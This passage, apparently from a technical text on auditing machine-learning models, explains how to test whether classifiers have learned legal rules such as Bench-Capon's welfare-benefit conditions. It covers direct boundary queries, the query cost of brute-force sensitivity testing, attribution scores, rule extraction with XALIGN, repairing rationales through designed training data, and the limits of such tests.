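| Absence | feature must be false | absent, not absent |
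| Capital | threshold | £2,999 and £3,000 |
| Contributions | number of true features | all 32 combinations, six of which qualify |
| Pensionable age | threshold that depends on another feature | women of 59 and 60, men of 64 and 65 |
| Distance | threshold whose direction depends on another feature | 49 and 50 miles, for each patient type |

These 46 cases check the limits, but a model could pass them all and still make mistakes further from those limits, such as accepting the spouse of an in-patient who lives 90 miles from the hospital. An auditor therefore also needs cases from across each feature's range.

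Conditions that share a feature are harder to test separately. Under the Dutch tort rule, breaching a statutory duty can make an act unlawful, but liability also requires that the duty was meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. To test unlawfulness alone, Steging and colleagues had to leave out cases in which the breached duty had some other purpose.

### The patient-distance condition

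A test of the distance condition starts with an applicant who meets the other five conditions, such as a woman of 70 who has paid all her contributions, is married to the patient, is in the UK and has £1,000. Only the patient type and the distance then vary. The table shows the decisions of a sound model, the opposite and additive models from the earlier example, and a model that ignores the distance condition.

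| Patient type and distance | Sound | Opposite | Additive | Ignores condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-patient, 20 miles | accept | refuse | refuse | accept |
| In-patient, 70 miles | refuse | accept | refuse | accept |
| Out-patient, 20 miles | refuse | accept | refuse | accept |
| Out-patient, 70 miles | accept | refuse | accept | accept |

The sound, opposite and additive models had identical bar plots, but these four queries tell them apart. The pattern of errors also suggests what went wrong:

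- If the model accepts all four applicants, as Bench-Capon's first networks did, the whole condition is missing.
- If its answers change with distance but not with patient type, patient type is missing.
- If every answer is wrong, the model uses both features but in the wrong direction. The auditor should check whether someone swapped the codes for in-patients and out-patients in the training data.
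- If it refuses only the nearby in-patient's spouse wrongly, it may be adding up the two features when it should be checking whether they match.

A model that switches at 40 miles would answer all four queries correctly, so to locate the threshold the auditor should test every whole number of miles from 0 to 100 for both patient types (202 queries). Repeating these queries with different applicants who also meet the other five conditions shows whether the model applies the distance condition to everyone. If the answers change when only the noise features change, the model is also using a spurious feature.

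Models with the same total score can make different errors. The additive model and the earlier lenient model both get three of the four cases right, but the additive model denies the benefit to someone who is entitled to it, while the lenient model grants it to someone who is not.

Accuracy is even less informative when most cases in a test set have the same correct answer, as in the imputability test for tort law. In his 2022 seminar slides, Steging reports a correlation of only 0.26 between the network's answers on that test and the correct ones, despite an accuracy of over 91%.

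### The cost of brute-force querying

Bilodeau and colleagues also recommend querying the model directly. They argue that a user with a precise question about how a model responds to changes can answer it by running the model enough times. In their example, the user asks whether the output rises by at least $\varepsilon$ anywhere when $p$ features each increase by up to $\delta$. The test tries $n$ random combinations of increases and reports a response if any of them raises the output.

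The test never raises a false alarm about a model that does not respond. To calculate how often it detects a real response, Bilodeau and colleagues assume that the output changes by at most $L$ for each unit of change in the features. If the output rises by $\varepsilon$ at some point, it must still be above its starting value at every point within $\varepsilon/L$ of there. For one feature, this gives an interval of width $2\varepsilon/L$ in a range of length $\delta$. For $p$ features, they give the sensitivity as

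$$\mathrm{Sens} = 1 - \left(1 - \left(\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{p}\right)^{n}.$$

They consider ten pixels of a possible watermark, with $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, and say that roughly 20,000 queries give a sensitivity of over 90%. Their formula requires about 22,000.

The formula also overestimates the chance of a hit, because it assumes that the whole interval lies inside the range. If the output rises only at the end of the range, half of the interval lies outside it, which halves the chance of a hit for each feature. A regular grid with three evenly spaced values per feature avoids this problem, because every point in the range is close enough to a query for the test to detect the response with certainty.

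| Features varied together | Random queries for 90% sensitivity, by the formula | Random queries if the rise is at the end of the range | Grid queries for certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 11 | 3 |
| 2 | 14 | 57 | 9 |
| 10 | about 22,000 | about 22.5 million | 59,049 |

Testing one or two features takes few queries, but the number needed grows exponentially with the number of features varied together. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no method of querying can avoid this growth without further assumptions about the model. The number of queries also depends on the model's Lipschitz constant, $L$. A model that jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold has no finite $L$, so a few queries could miss the jump. This hardly matters for the welfare benefit, because distance and age take only 101 values each and an auditor can try them all.

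To check all 2,016 pairs of features in the welfare benefit, an auditor could start with one eligible applicant, change each feature to one other value, and then change each pair together. This takes 1 + 64 + 2,016 = 2,081 queries, which takes little compute for a small network. If the new distance is on the other side of 50 miles, patient type and distance would be the only pair in a sound model for which either change alone disqualifies the applicant but both together do not.

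But like interaction values, this search cannot identify an interaction that the network lacks. Checking groups of three adds 41,664 queries, and checking every possible group would take about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$.

### Using attributions to choose what to test

When a model has too many features to test them all, attribution scores can help an auditor decide which to test first. High-scoring features that do not appear in the rule may be spurious, and low-scoring features that the rule needs may be missing. In the SHAP plot for the network trained on 2,400 type A cases, ten of the top 20 features were noise, which leaves ten suspect features to test instead of 52. The auditor can change each of them in a varied set of applicants, including some who barely qualify, and see whether any decision changes.

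Two relevant features, gender and patient type, were absent from the same plot. The auditor can test gender by comparing men and women aged 60 to 64. The four queries in the earlier table are enough to show whether the network uses patient type for this applicant.

Attribution scores are a poor basis for choosing which conditions of the rule to test. In this network, searching for interactions only among the 20 highest-scoring features would have reduced the number of pairs from 2,016 to 190, but it would also have excluded patient type, and therefore the pair that the network had failed to learn. High scores don't make a test unnecessary either, since distance and patient type both scored highly in the larger type A network.

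### Extracted rules beside attributions

Some models contain rules that a program can extract and an auditor can compare with the intended rule. *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that extracts such rules from random forests. The tool follows each path through each decision tree and records the conditions on it, such as a loan duration above a certain number of months. It then divides each feature's values into ranges and shows how many rules for a given outcome use each range, alongside the average SHAP and LIME scores for cases in that range.

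They tried it on the German Credit dataset, which labels 1,000 loan applicants as good or bad risks. For long loans and large amounts, the rules and the attribution methods generally agreed. For a feature recording an applicant's other instalment plans, three attribution methods agreed with one another, but the rules indicated the opposite effect.

Kathirgamanathan and colleagues advise caution about this feature. The contradiction may arise because the tool gives a rule that affects hardly any applicants the same weight as one that affects most of them. A direct test could settle the matter by changing this feature for each of the 300 test applicants and recording whether the predicted risk rises or falls.

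The display would not help with the distance condition, because it averages signed scores over all cases in a range, and the scores for in-patients' spouses would cancel those for out-patients' spouses. With equal numbers of each, both a sound model and the opposite model would have an average score of 0 below 50 miles and above it. The additive model would have averages of −0.25 and +0.25, so the unsound model would show the clearest pattern. The extracted rules would be more useful if the auditor could read them whole, because a rule such as "in-patient and under 50 miles" states the combination, which counts for single features leave out.

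All three specialists who evaluated the tool agreed that it would help them avoid trusting a model too much, but only one said they understood why the model had made a prediction. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues have not yet used the contradictions to improve a model.

### Repairing a rationale

When a model fails a direct test, the condition it failed indicates what kind of training data it needs. For the welfare benefit, training on type B data unmasked the effect of distance.

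Steging and colleagues tested this kind of repair on their generated cases about the right to a fair trial. The SHAP plot for the original network showed that it used all 32 features, although it had not fully learned two of the five issues. Training on cases in which at most one issue failed improved the results on those two issues and raised the SHAP values of their features. The correlation on ordinary tests also rose slightly, to 99.90.

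They then made the training data worse in three ways, while keeping the test cases perfect:

- **Small data.** With training sets of 10 to 40,000 cases, the specially designed data gave better results than ordinary data. The advantage was greatest for small sets, which are common in legal research.
- **Inconsistent data.** They reversed a share of the yes-no features at random without changing the outcomes. The designed data gave better results on ordinary tests as long as the share was below 30%, and tended to do so on the issue tests up to about 40%.
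- **Incomplete data.** They replaced some values with 0.5 to represent unknown facts. The rule has a default for unknown facts, so these cases still had a correct outcome.

Steging and colleagues conclude that the method can improve both performance and rationales under such conditions. But the random errors in their data are a mild form of inconsistency. They mention that courts may interpret the law differently than they did twenty years ago. Old cases would then all follow the same outdated rule, and designed data based on the current rule would have to outweigh them.

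The designed data may also be hard to obtain. Among 50,000 type A cases, only about 190 would fail exactly one condition, and about 22 of those would fail on distance alone. An auditor could not find enough such cases in past decisions and would need a program or an expert to decide new ones.

The repaired model also needs testing on data unlike its new training data. The cases in the Patient-Distance test resemble type B cases, so a network trained on type B data has an advantage on that test. Training on cases that fail one condition can also make a network slightly worse on cases that fail several. With 2,400 training cases, this training lowered accuracy on type A cases by almost three points.

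### Limits of direct tests

Passing every test does not prove that a model has learned the rule. Even without the noise features, the welfare benefit has about 52 billion different possible applicants. If a model gets 1,000 random test cases right, its error rate on cases of that kind could still be as high as 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level, and the result is little evidence about other kinds. The tort rule has only 1,024 possible cases, so Steging and colleagues could check them all. But they point out that if all the cases are available, a lookup table could replace the network.

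Test cases can also be unrealistic. The Age-Gender test includes children who are married to the patient and have paid at least four years of contributions. A network that accepts them has not learned the rule, but this error affects no real applicants. Wrongly accepting women of 55 is more serious, so an auditor should report which errors could affect real applicants.

The greatest limitation of testing the rule directly is that somebody has to know the intended rule, which is why Bench-Capon invented his welfare benefit. When nobody can write the rule down in full, an expert may still be able to explain why a particular decision is wrong. Steging and colleagues describe an experiment in which an expert did this for a program that learned rules from the welfare-benefit data. After the expert explained six misclassified cases, the program's rules were very accurate, with only a slight error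 in the distance threshold.

For areas without a complete rule, Steging advises, "Test what you do know." A bank may be unable to state its whole lending policy but still know that a higher income should never turn an approval into a refusal, and that postcode should make no difference. An auditor can test both by changing one feature at a time. But the earlier lending model with the wrong income requirement would pass both tests. To catch that error, someone at the bank would have to decide whether an applicant with an income of 25 and repayments of 10 should get a loan.
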